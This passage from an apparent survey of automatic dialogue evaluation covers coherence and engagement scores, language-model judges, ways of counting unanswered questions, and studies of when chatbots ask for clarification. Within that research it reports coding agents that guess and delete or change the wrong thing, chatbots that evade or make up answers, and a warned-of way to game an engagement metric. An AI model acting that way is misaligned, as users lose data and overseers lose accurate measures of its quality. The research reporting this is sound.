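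Traces of rewriting could help explain another of DEAM's results. Programs trained on shuffled chats did no better than guessing at spotting DEAM's damaged chats, while DEAM did better on shuffled ones. Ghazarian and colleagues take this as a sign that DEAM's damage is subtler than shuffling. They may be right, but the programs trained on shuffled human sentences were also never trained on rewritten ones.

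Traces of rewriting can't so easily explain DEAM's match with human ratings, because nobody rewrote the conversations in FED or DSTC9. But people found Mitsuku, one of the two chatbots in FED, much less coherent than the other partners. A program that merely recognised Mitsuku's style could therefore get a fair correlation without judging individual conversations well. Reporting the correlation separately for each partner would show whether DEAM did this.

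### What another team found

In *FineD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) ran the published version of DEAM themselves and got almost the same correlations with coherence, 0.47 on FED and 0.18 on DSTC9. They also ran *DynaEval*, which some of them had built, and it scored 0.42 on FED, far from the −0.36 that Ghazarian and colleagues got after retraining it. DEAM's lead over a properly working *DynaEval* is therefore small. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that their retrained *DynaEval* did poorly because they gave it fewer negative examples than its makers had.

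Zhang and colleagues also compared DEAM with ratings of other qualities in FED.

| Quality | DEAM's correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Topic depth | 0.62 |
| Informativeness | 0.59 |
| Likeability | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 0.47 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.37 |

DEAM was best at finding conversations that covered a topic in depth, as expected if it had learned mostly from the deleted details. The lower figure for inquisitiveness is evidence against DEAM simply rewarding questions, though it doesn't rule out that possibility.

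Zhang and colleagues give an example of a chatbot that keeps failing to answer. Asked what friendship means, it gives a circular definition and then refuses to discuss it. Later, asked to complete an unfinished statement, it only repeats part of it. People ranked the conversation 119th out of 125 for overall quality, but DEAM ranked it 78th. The example shows that a program trained on decreased engagement can still rate an evasive bot too highly, but it doesn't show how often DEAM makes such mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues chose it to promote their own score.

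#### A more direct way to learn about answers

Zhang and colleagues found a way to train a program on poor answers without making any conversations worse. They used an existing program to rate, from 0 to 1, how well each answer in a human chat fitted its question. They then treated chats with an average rating below 0.85 as bad examples and chats with an average above 0.99 as good ones. In one bad example, a customer responds to "isn't it?" by saying they have one last question, and the existing program rates the match at 0.39.

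They trained RoBERTa on pairs of chats, one good and one bad, to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = max(0, score of bad chat − score of good chat + 0.1)

The loss is zero when the good chat scores at least 0.1 higher than the bad one. People wrote both chats, so the program can't use traces of rewriting to tell them apart.

On FED, this method had a correlation of 0.50 with coherence, compared with 0.39 for shuffling whole conversations. Using both methods raised the correlation to 0.53. These are averages over ten training runs, so they should be steadier than DEAM's single results. The gain over shuffling is better evidence for the value of questions and answers than DEAM's ablation, because this method targets the fit between questions and answers. The difference between 0.50 and DEAM's 0.47 is too small to mean much with 125 conversations.

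The method can still miss ignored questions because it averages the ratings of all the answers in a chat. If a chat contains ten questions, with nine answers rated 1 and one rated 0, the average is 0.90. That is too high for a bad example, so the chat would be left out of the training. A chat with ten slightly vague answers, each rated 0.84, would count as bad even though every question was answered.

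DEAM did poorly on the conversations from See and colleagues' study of question rates, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's ratings of how well the chatbot listened. A single person rated each conversation, so the ratings are noisy. But noise can't fully explain DEAM's low correlation, because Zhang and colleagues' coherence score reached 0.30 on the same ratings.

Ghazarian and colleagues give two reasons why every program did badly on DSTC9. First, the conversations are about twice as long as FED's, and programs may have to cut off the end. This probably matters less for DEAM, because its code allows 512 word pieces and they give the average length as 318, so most conversations should fit. Second, raters agreed less, with correlations of about 0.57 compared with more than 0.8 for most qualities in FED. By a rough calculation, these noisier ratings would lower DEAM's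 result only from 0.47 to a little above 0.4. Most of the drop to 0.19 must come from something else, such as faults in the newer chatbots that DEAM hadn't learned to recognise.

### Whether these scores work on current models

Researchers still use trained coherence scores on text from large language models, with little evidence that the scores still work on such text. *Confabulation* (2024) used DEAM this way and found that more story-like texts scored as more coherent. But stories tend to contain detail, and DEAM learned to treat missing detail as incoherence, so part of this link may come from DEAM's training.

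*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) used two newer scores that judge one reply at a time. It averaged each score over every turn after the first, so a missing answer can have little effect on the result. In a 20-turn conversation, if one reply falls from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale and the others stay the same, the average drops by only 0.21.

The chatbots in FED date from 2020 or earlier, so a good result there doesn't show that a score can judge a current model. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) argues that the usual test sets share this problem and concentrate on outdated criteria, and it calls for human ratings of conversations with newer models. No published study seems to have compared DEAM with such ratings. Current models seldom write sentences like "I am too crowded", so a score that relies on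 odd sentences would have little to detect.

The meaning of "coherence" also varies between tests. *Soda-Eval* (2024) regrouped the 16 ABC-Eval labels and put only two under coherence, those for contradicting oneself and contradicting one's partner. A program could do well by that definition without detecting any ignored questions.

Other teams have tried replies that are harder to detect as wrong than random ones. *DRE* (2025) describes negative examples that repeat words from the conversation or use closely related words but don't make sense as a reply. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) combined AMR graphs with a large language model, and its scores matched human judgments of such replies better than earlier methods did. These examples are closer to the fluent dodge in Rogers and Norton's debate, but they don't cover a reply that stays on topic without answering the question.

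The newer *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) keeps a record of the whole conversation, using a language model to extract facts from each turn and add them to a graph. A program then checks each new reply for contradictions, sudden changes of topic and poor fit with the user's message. Shil and Samui report that this method matches human judgments better than existing ones and catches more inconsistencies in long conversations.

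But its test of fit is weak for unanswered questions. It compares the user's message with each sentence of the reply and uses the closest match in meaning. In the concert chat, "The band was good, though the hall was far too hot" should score well, even though it doesn't answer whether the partner would go again. Shil and Samui also require each reply's score to depend only on what has happened so far, so the score can't reflect an answer that comes later.

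To evaluate current models, researchers increasingly have a large language model rate the conversation instead of a person, which is called using a language-model judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) used one to rate the coherence of coding assistants from 1 to 3, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's (weighted kappa 0.51).

Deliberately flawed conversations are still useful for testing these judges. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations with a planned flaw, such as the chatbot failing to ask for clarification, and checks beforehand that the flaw could arise naturally. That flaw could not arise if the user asked only precise questions, because the chatbot would have nothing to clarify.

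The same approach could produce the examples that DEAM lacks. A language model could take a chat in which someone answers a question and replace the answer with an equally fluent remark on the same topic that doesn't answer it. As a control, the model could reword the answer without changing its content. A score sensitive to unanswered questions would be lower for the first version than for the original chat, and about the same for the second.

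## Automatic scores for engagement and for ignored questions

DEAM and similar programs learn to judge coherence from conversations that researchers have deliberately made incoherent. Engagement is harder to teach this way, because a dull reply may have nothing wrong with it. Researchers have instead used people's ratings, reactions on social media, and predictions of what a listener would say next. More recently, they have asked large language models to judge conversations, and sometimes to list faults, including ignored questions.

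### Learning from ratings

The Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, measured engagement by how many turns and minutes a conversation lasted. But a conversation can run long because the two sides keep misunderstanding each other. For example, if a user has to ask three times how a concert was, the extra turns count as engagement.

In *Predictive Engagement* (2019), Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues instead judged each reply separately. Their program uses BERT, a language model for analysing text, to convert each word of a message and its reply into 768 numbers that reflect the word's meaning in context. It combines these into one set for the message and one for the reply, and a small neural network uses both sets to score how engaging the reply is, from 0 to 1.

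The team had no large collection of rated replies, so they took ratings of whole conversations from another chatbot competition, ConvAI, and gave every exchange the rating of its conversation. To check these labels, crowdworkers rated 297 exchanges from 50 of the conversations. The average rating of a conversation's exchanges correlated at 0.85 with the rating of the whole conversation. The correlation was only 0.60 for single exchanges, so a fair number of the labels must have been wrong, as when a good conversation contained a dull reply.

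After further training on 300 labelled exchanges, the engagement scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings of the overall quality of human-written replies. For replies from an older chatbot, the correlation was 0.16 at best. Most of those replies were off topic, and people probably don't care how engaging a reply is if it makes no sense. Ghazarian and colleagues therefore averaged the engagement score with a relevance score. Across all 600 replies, the combined score had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for relevance alone.

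The program doesn't seem to have simply learned to reward questions. In one example, the reply "OK. Anything else?" to some safety advice scored only 0.14 for engagement.

### Learning from reactions on Reddit

*EnDex* (2022) trains on Reddit users' reactions to one another's posts instead of on ratings. It combines four signs that a post engaged its readers.

| Sign | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
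| Replies (r) | How many replies the post received | 3 |
| Attention (a) | Whether people edited their replies, and how specific the replies were | 3 |
| Emotion (e) | Positive emotion in the replies | 2 |
| Votes (v) | Upvotes minus downvotes | 1 |

The counts of replies and votes allow for how popular the discussion was. A post with 100 replies is more engaging than a post with one, but not 100 times more, so the method converts each count x to x/(x + α), where α is the median count. With the published medians and weights, the score is:

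E = [3 × r/(r + 1) + 3 × a/(a + 18) + 2e + v/(v + 2)] / 9

The first fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, for one reply and 0.99 for 100 replies. The paper writes the formula as a weighted sum, but dividing that sum by 9, the total of the weights, gives results that match its published averages.

The team discarded posts with middling scores, which left about 40,000 engaging and 40,000 unengaging posts. They then trained RoBERTa to distinguish the two groups. The trained model needs only the text, not the reactions. The table compares its Spearman correlations with those of Predictive Engagement and of a simple rule that checks whether a reply contains a question.

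| Replies rated by people | Question rule | Predictive Engagement, with further training | *EnDex* | *EnDex*, with some damaged replies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The 600 replies from *Predictive Engagement* | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| FED | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Reddit | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

On FED, the question rule did better than every trained program in the table. Only the original version of Predictive Engagement, without the further training, did slightly better than the rule, at 0.34. FED consists of small talk, where asking a question is an easy way to keep the conversation going. Elsewhere the rule was much weaker, so developers can't use it as a general measure of engagement. But its result on FED shows that a program can match engagement ratings moderately well without understanding the conversation.

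Reactions on Reddit are also an imperfect guide to what a chatbot should say. *EnDex* scores posts higher when they draw positive emotion, partly to avoid rewarding aggressive posts. If a user's grandfather has died, a kind question about him may well draw a sad reply, which would lower the question's score.

### Predicting what the user would say

Mehri and Eskenazi, who collected the FED ratings, also built the FED metric, a score that needs no training examples. It uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, to stand in for the user. If DialoGPT is more likely to respond "Wow! Very interesting" than "That's really boring", the chatbot's reply counts as interesting.

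For each quality, they wrote up to four positive responses, p, and one to four negative ones, n. With c for the conversation so far and r for the chatbot's reply, the score is:

score = Σ log P(p | c, r) − Σ log P(n | c, r)

Suppose there is one response of each kind, and DialoGPT gives the positive one a probability of 0.0004 and the negative one 0.0001. The score is then log 4, or about 1.39. The formula for scoring a whole conversation leaves out r.

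Scores from the version of DialoGPT that did best overall had a correlation with people's ratings of single replies of 0.41 for "interesting" and 0.32 for "engaging". For whole conversations, the correlation was 0.44 for overall quality but only 0.25 for coherence. It was 0.16 for inquisitiveness, which could be due to chance. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that Reddit users respond differently to interesting and boring posts but rarely comment on qualities such as consistency, so DialoGPT had little opportunity to learn about those.

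For most single-reply qualities, including engagement, DialoGPT was given only the chatbot's latest reply, so its scores couldn't reflect whether the user had just asked something. A developer could give it the whole conversation and add a negative response such as "You didn't answer my question". That might detect blatant evasions but could miss subtler ones, because DialoGPT was trained on what people wrote, and people don't complain about evasions they don't notice.

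Mehri and Eskenazi also warn that a chatbot could game the metric with replies that invite particular responses. A bot that ended every message with "Isn't that amazing?" might well make "Wow!" a more likely reply.

### What a language-model judge is told

A language-model judge doesn't need a list of likely responses. Its instructions usually contain the conversation, a definition of each quality, a scale and a format for the verdict. If its definitions differ even slightly from those used by the human raters it is meant to match, the judge and the raters may be rating different things.

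This happened in DSTC12, a 2025 competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Undergraduates chatted with six chatbots from late 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and rated the conversations afterwards. The organisers' own judge, a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, rated ten qualities from 1 to 5 in one go. The table shows the Spearman correlations between its scores and the students' ratings for five of these qualities.

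| Quality | What the students rated | What the judge rated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How much the chatbot tried to get to know them | Whether it explored the topic or encouraged deeper discussion | 0.23 |
| Proactivity | Whether it moved the conversation along different topics | Whether it anticipated the user's needs | −0.02 |
| Relevance | Whether replies addressed the context or query well | Whether every reply was relevant to what came before | 0.23 |
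| Non-repetition | How repetitive it was | Whether it avoided needless repetition | 0.39 |
| Overall | How the conversation was | The chatbot's overall performance | 0.38 |

A chatbot might ask a student looking for a flat probing questions about rents and neighbourhoods but show no interest in the student as a person. If the judge and the student both follow their instructions, the judge should give the chatbot a high mark for curiosity and the student should give it a low one.

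Across all ten qualities, the judge's average correlation was 0.17, which beat both competing teams. The organisers ignored minus signs in case a team had reversed a scale, and this raised the average from 0.12. The rules allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about judges built on larger models.

All the automatic scores also favoured Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Mendonça and colleagues don't know why. A consistent error like this is more serious than random noise, because rating more conversations averages out the noise but would still leave the wrong chatbot ranked first.

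#### Good results that did not last

*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025), a paper by one of the teams, reports that a trained program's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with relevance ratings on the conversations the team used for checking during development, but −0.10 on those in the final test. The program's correlation with curiosity ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.09, while a prompted language model's rose from −0.02 to 0.37.

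The team suspects that the program overfitted, or learned quirks of its training data, and points to inconsistent rating scales. Most of the development ratings for these qualities lay between 6 and 10, although the scale ran to 100. If some groups of students had used a ten-point scale and others the full range, a program could have done well just by recognising which group a conversation came from, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

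The conversations were also long. Chatbot turns in the final test averaged 193 words, compared with 12 in FED, so Elizabeth and colleagues tried showing the judge only part of a conversation, such as the first and last fifths, or summaries of the longest turns. The choice of part affected the results slightly more than the choice of language model. Cutting out the middle may do little harm to a general impression, but it makes a check for ignored questions unreliable. A question near the start would seem unanswered if its answer fell in the missing part, and the judge would never see a question asked in the middle.

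### Asking a judge to name the fault

*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge a chatbot's replies. GPT-4o received a description of the chatbot, the conversation so far, the latest reply and a list of 26 possible faults. Seventeen were the errors in Higashinaka and colleagues' taxonomy, including "ignore question". The other nine, such as failing to update information, were for chatbots with a task to do. GPT-4o first had to decide whether the reply caused a breakdown, meaning that the user would find it hard to continue smoothly. If so, it listed every fault that applied.

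This order makes it easy to miss a half answer. In the concert chat, the reply "The band was good, though the hall was far too hot" leaves a question unanswered, but the user can carry on without difficulty. A judge that follows the instructions will find no breakdown and so will never choose "ignore question".

The team checked the verdicts against people's judgments of older chatbots. The last row of the table shows the score a program would get by calling every reply a breakdown.

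| | English: accuracy | English: F1 | Japanese: accuracy | Japanese: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an earlier, shorter prompt | 65% | 0.73 | 82% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with the list of faults | 67% | 0.76 | 84% | 0.83 |
| Always "breakdown" | 65% | 0.79 | 47% | 0.64 |

The list helped in both languages, mainly because the judge missed fewer breakdowns. The judge was clearly useful on the Japanese conversations. On the English ones, it barely beat the fixed answer on accuracy and did worse on F1, because people marked 65% of those replies as breakdowns. F1 doesn't count good replies that the judge correctly identifies, so a program that marks every reply as a breakdown scores better than it should.

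The judge had more trouble naming the fault. On 2,200 Japanese replies, its list of faults matched the human labels exactly 19% of the time and had no labels in common with them 47% of the time. Mayr and colleagues don't report a separate figure for "ignore question".

They also had GPT-4o rate whole conversations, telling it to be strict because its ratings had been too high in early trials. On FED, its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.55 for DEAM and 0.44 for the FED metric. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.27 for conversations with a practical goal, such as booking a hotel. FED has been public since 2020, so some of it may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

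### Detecting a kind of fault for the first time

A list of faults covers only those that someone has thought of. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a program could group together faults of a kind it wasn't trained on. A language model first summarises the conversation, emphasising anything wrong in the last reply. Two copies of BERT convert the conversation and the summary into numbers, and a clustering method groups similar cases. If a group doesn't match a known fault, the language model that wrote the summaries names and defines it.

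In one test, the team removed the fault "ignore question" from the training data. This fault occurs when a system fails to address a user's question, giving neither a relevant response nor a clarification. The program correctly identified 21% of these cases, about twice what random guessing among nine faults would achieve. Although the program missed most cases, the language model named the group "Unaddressed Request" and gave a definition close to the original.

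On the ABC-Eval conversations, which were between people and real chatbots, the figure for the similar "Ignore" label was 61%, though the test set had only nine examples. The 21% came from artificial conversations that a language model had generated to contain faults.

GPT-4o did no better on the artificial set. It was given definitions of all nine faults but examples of only some. Depending on how many examples were missing, it was right 15% to 19% of the time for faults with examples and 11% to 17% for the others. Petrak and colleagues found that it often confused similar labels, such as ignoring a user's request and ignoring their expectations, which accounts for some of the errors. Every test conversation ended with a faulty reply, so these figures don't measure how often a method would wrongly flag a good one.

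### Faults in newer chatbots

*Soda-Eval* used GPT-4 to produce 122,648 judgments of single replies from 10,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. GPT-4 first listed any faults in a reply and then gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. The judgments cost about 13 cents a conversation, compared with about $5 for human raters using the shorter version of ABC-Eval.

A reply has a coherence fault if it "contradicts or ignores prior information in the dialogue", a definition broad enough to include ignored questions. It has an engagement fault if it lacks a behaviour or emotion that the situation calls for. GPT-4 found coherence faults in 6.9% of replies, engagement faults in 6.5%, and no fault in about three-quarters. The coherence figure counts contradictions and ignored information together, so developers can't use it to determine how many questions went unanswered.

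People who checked 200 of GPT-4's verdicts judged 86% of them correct on average, but they agreed with one another only modestly (kappa 0.36). A majority accepted 77% of the coherence faults in the sample and all five of the fluency faults. Similarly, the smaller models that the team tested usually recognised poor grammar but often missed problems of coherence, common sense and engagement. A model has to compare turns to find a contradiction or an ignored question, but it can find a grammatical error in a single sentence.

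In a further test, five people rated 100 replies and could then revise their ratings after seeing GPT-4's list of faults. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Most revisions lowered the rating, and the ratings moved closest to GPT-4's where it had reported a coherence fault. People may have overlooked real faults until prompted to look, as in Rogers and Norton's debate experiment. They may also have deferred to GPT-4. The test can't separate these explanations because nobody saw a false list.

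#### Why old test sets mislead

Before the main study, the researchers read 100 of the GPT-3.5 conversations themselves and compared the faults with those in the older ABC-Eval chatbots.

| Fault | GPT-3.5 conversations | ABC-Eval chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Coherence (here, contradictions only) | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |

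Relevance problems had disappeared, but contradictions were as common as before. A judge that is good at spotting irrelevant replies could therefore do very well on an old test set but have almost nothing to find in newer conversations.

The comparison exaggerates the change, however. The 48% includes every change of topic, many of them harmless. GPT-3.5 also wrote both the questions and the answers, so it was not tested on real users who ask two things at once or express themselves badly. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the faults of current chatbots may have changed again.

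### Long replies and replies that stay on topic

Language-model judges tend to prefer helpful, wordy replies. *Soda-Eval* reports signs of this in GPT-4's verdicts on engagement. Most of the engagement faults GPT-4 listed were short or unspecific replies such as "ok" or "sure". People might find some of these acceptable, since "sure" is often enough of an answer to a friend's request.

This preference is a problem for detecting evasions, which tended to be long in the Romanian presidential interviews. A developer can test for it by adding a sentence with no new information to a reply and checking that the score doesn't rise. A similar test for fluency is to add a few typing errors to a complete answer and compare its score with that of a polished reply that doesn't answer the question. Elizabeth and colleagues also mention a known bias of judges towards text written by the same model. Using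 a judge from a different company should reduce that risk.

An on-topic reply that answers nothing is harder to guard against, because many instructions tell the judge to check only the topic. Elizabeth and colleagues defined relevance in their prompt as giving answers "related or useful to what is happening or being talked about". The remark about the band and the hot hall is related to the concert, so a judge could correctly give it full marks under that definition. The Grok-4-Fast program in SemEval-2026 Task 6 had explicit labels for evasion but still missed most dodges.

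Questions can also lead a judge to score a chatbot too highly. In one of Mayr and colleagues' test conversations, a user asked for a table for two at a named pub on Friday at seven. Two turns later, the chatbot asked whether they wanted a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi. A judge told to reward chatbots for exploring the user's needs might reward this question, even though it shows the chatbot had lost track of the request.

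### Counting unresolved questions

A more direct approach is to have the judge find the answer to each question instead of giving a general impression. A simple version has four steps:

1. List every question the user asked, splitting messages that contain more than one. Merge repeats, and leave out rhetorical questions and any that the chatbot had no chance to answer.
2. For each question, search all the chatbot's later turns for an answer and copy out the exact words. A program can then confirm that those words appear in the conversation.
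3. If there is no answer, look for a reason, such as a refusal or "I don't know", or for a sign that the user withdrew the question.
4. Mark each question as answered, closed without an answer, or open.

The result is:

unresolved share = open questions / questions the user asked

For the concert message, "How was the concert, and would you go again?", the five replies should give these results.

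| Reply | "How was the concert?" | "Would you go again?" | Unresolved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loud and a bit too long, but yes, I'd go again." | Answered: "Loud and a bit too long" | Answered: "yes, I'd go again" | 0% |
| "The band was good, though the hall was far too hot." | Answered: "The band was good" | Open | 50% |
| "I've been looking for a new bike all week." | Open | Open | 100% |
| "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry." | Closed | Closed | 0% |
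| "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" | Open | Open | 100% so far |

The half answer now loses marks, which it wouldn't have under a relevance rating. But the result depends on splitting the message correctly. A program that counts question marks would find only one question, accept "The band was good" as the answer and report 0%. A generous judge could also reach 0% by taking the complaint about the heat as a hint that the partner wouldn't go back. Asking the judge to quote the answer exactly stops the judge from inventing one, but it doesn't prevent this reading, because "the hall was far too hot" is in the reply.

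The question asked in reply gets the worst possible result, even though it may be a sensible response. If both questions were answered later, the share of ignored questions would fall to 0%, so the check should run on finished conversations or at least report recent questions separately.

Some errors would remain even with perfect labelling. A false answer counts as an answer, so a chatbot that makes things up will score better than one that sometimes loses track of a question. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would have 0% ignored questions, so the share of questions that get a reply but no answer should be reported separately. The count also gives "How are you?" the same weight as a question about the dose of a medicine.

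Short conversations can distort the result when a developer averages each conversation's share of unanswered questions. If one user asks a single question and gets no answer, and another asks nine and gets eight answers, the average share is about 56%. If the questions are pooled, two of the ten went unanswered, or 20%. The pooled figure is usually more informative, though a few users who ask many questions can dominate it.

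A judge also needs checking against human labels for the same questions, and high agreement is not enough when open questions are rare. Suppose 100 of users' 2,000 questions remain open. A judge that finds 80% of the open questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 questions correctly and 95 wrongly. It will label about 94% of all questions correctly, but it will put the share of open questions at 8.75% when the true figure is 5%.

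If the developer knows both error rates from the human labels, the overall figure can be corrected:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new conversations, so a developer who switches to a chatbot with much longer replies should label a fresh sample. It also doesn't identify which 95 of the 175 flagged questions had been answered, so someone has to read the flagged questions to find them.

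## When a non-answer is helpful and an engaging question is not

An evaluator who rewards every answer and every question, and marks down every non-answer, will sometimes prefer the worse chatbot. Suppose a user types "delete the old backup" and there are two old backups. A chatbot that picks one and deletes it appears to have done what the user asked, while one that asks "Which one, March or June?" has left the request open. A clarifying question, an admission of not knowing or an open refusal with a reason can help a user more than a reply that looks complete. Other questions can hold a user's attention without helping them.

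### What guessing costs

The harm from guessing is easiest to measure in programming, where tests show whether the result works. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and questioned a second language model, which played the client and had the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help. It passed a task only if its software passed every test. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models passed under three conditions.

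| | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking closed 62% of the gap between guessing and knowing everything. The gap is probably smaller for everyday requests, because the tests here depended on details that nobody could reliably guess, such as how to start the program and what its output should look like. The instructions also told the agents to ask about such details, so the results show how much the answers helped, but not whether agents would ask unprompted. Agents also misdescribed some of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, about 3% to 6% of them across nine models.

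A wrong guess can also do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an out-of-date branch of code. Each job was worded in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it named the target and how much harm a mistake could do. When the instruction named the target exactly and the agent went ahead, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could do serious harm (64.0%) as when it could not (65.5%).

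Counting successes isn't enough to compare the models. DeepSeek-v4 did the job safely in 36.8% of runs, more than any other model in the test, but it changed the wrong thing or went too far in 46.3% and asked the user a question in only 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, did the job safely in 21.4% of runs, overstepped in 27.0% and asked in 44.5%. Most people would rather give Haiku access to their backups, even though it safely completed fewer jobs.

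Ji and colleagues also sorted the runs in which an agent did nothing into asking, refusing and deferring, where deferring means stopping after a plan or a trial run. Only asking tells the user what to supply. The nine-label scheme for political interviews classes a request for clarification as a clear non-reply. That label is accurate, but an evaluator who only counted non-replies would penalise the agent that asked.

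### Whether models ask when they should

Older models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. But when they just had to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

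Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect ambiguity but don't show it. The recognition figures probably overstate how much ambiguity the models detect, because most models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labeled every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. The task may also have discouraged the models from asking questions, since it called for an answer.

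Later models differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports on three models that worked on office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user questions.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked at least once | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None asked |

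The timing of questions matters as well as their frequency, because an agent that asks halfway through a job may already have done the first half based on a guess. These figures, from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), cover 100 sessions per model, and newer models may behave differently.

The software around a model also affects how often the model asks questions. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a trial run. They suspect this is because Codex makes asking an obvious option.

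Telling a model to ask more doesn't reliably help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted in this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

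gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the user's reply to a clarifying question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. "Do you mean the 1982 film?" could produce a gain like that, while "Could you tell me more?" might produce almost none if the user had no idea what to add. The calculation needs a known correct answer, so it can't score a question in an open-ended chat, but any evaluator can still use the principle that a clarifying question is worth asking if the answer could change what comes next.

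### How users respond to being asked

People often accept a delay if the questions seem relevant. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), ten people discussed their own symptoms with two versions of a Google chatbot. One version answered at once, and the other asked questions for at least four turns first. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions. An evaluator who judged only the first reply would have marked that version down.

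In a larger test, 130 people used both a chatbot trained to ask about their situation and an ordinary one. They found the first more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The chatbot that asked questions also had a different layout, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, which may explain part of the difference.

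The separate column was added because only one of ten people had directly answered the chatbot's questions when they appeared inside long answers. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone got one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest someone to fit the lock, as the user wanted, but that person couldn't come within the required week.

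| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions helped, because people later made fewer requests for options that suited them better. But those who had answered questions felt less need to double-check, and they accepted faults more often in parts of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%), perhaps because they felt the matter was settled. The recommendations also matched their stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. Either way, higher satisfaction after a clarifying question doesn't show that the answer was right.

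### Admitting ignorance

Admitting ignorance is useful when the alternative is a false answer, but users don't necessarily reward it. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred false answers to refusals.

Models have had little incentive to admit ignorance. In Su and Cardie's tests, models typically answered more than 95% of the questions and almost never refused or said they needed more information. Su and Cardie blame this on training that rewards replies people find helpful. Their questions were ambiguous rather than unanswerable, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models handle questions they can't answer.

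The scoring rule matters here. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a chatbot loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points instead, and the chatbot has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the chatbot should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 4, which might suit a question about the dose of a medicine, the threshold rises to 80%. A low c makes sense for small talk about films, because a wrong guess does little harm and constant disclaimers would spoil the chat.

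An evaluator also has to check that an admission of ignorance is true. A chatbot that has been given the concert's finishing time shouldn't get credit for "I don't know when it ended." If it doesn't have that information, "I don't know, but the venue's website should list it" tells the user where to look.

### Refusals and safe replies

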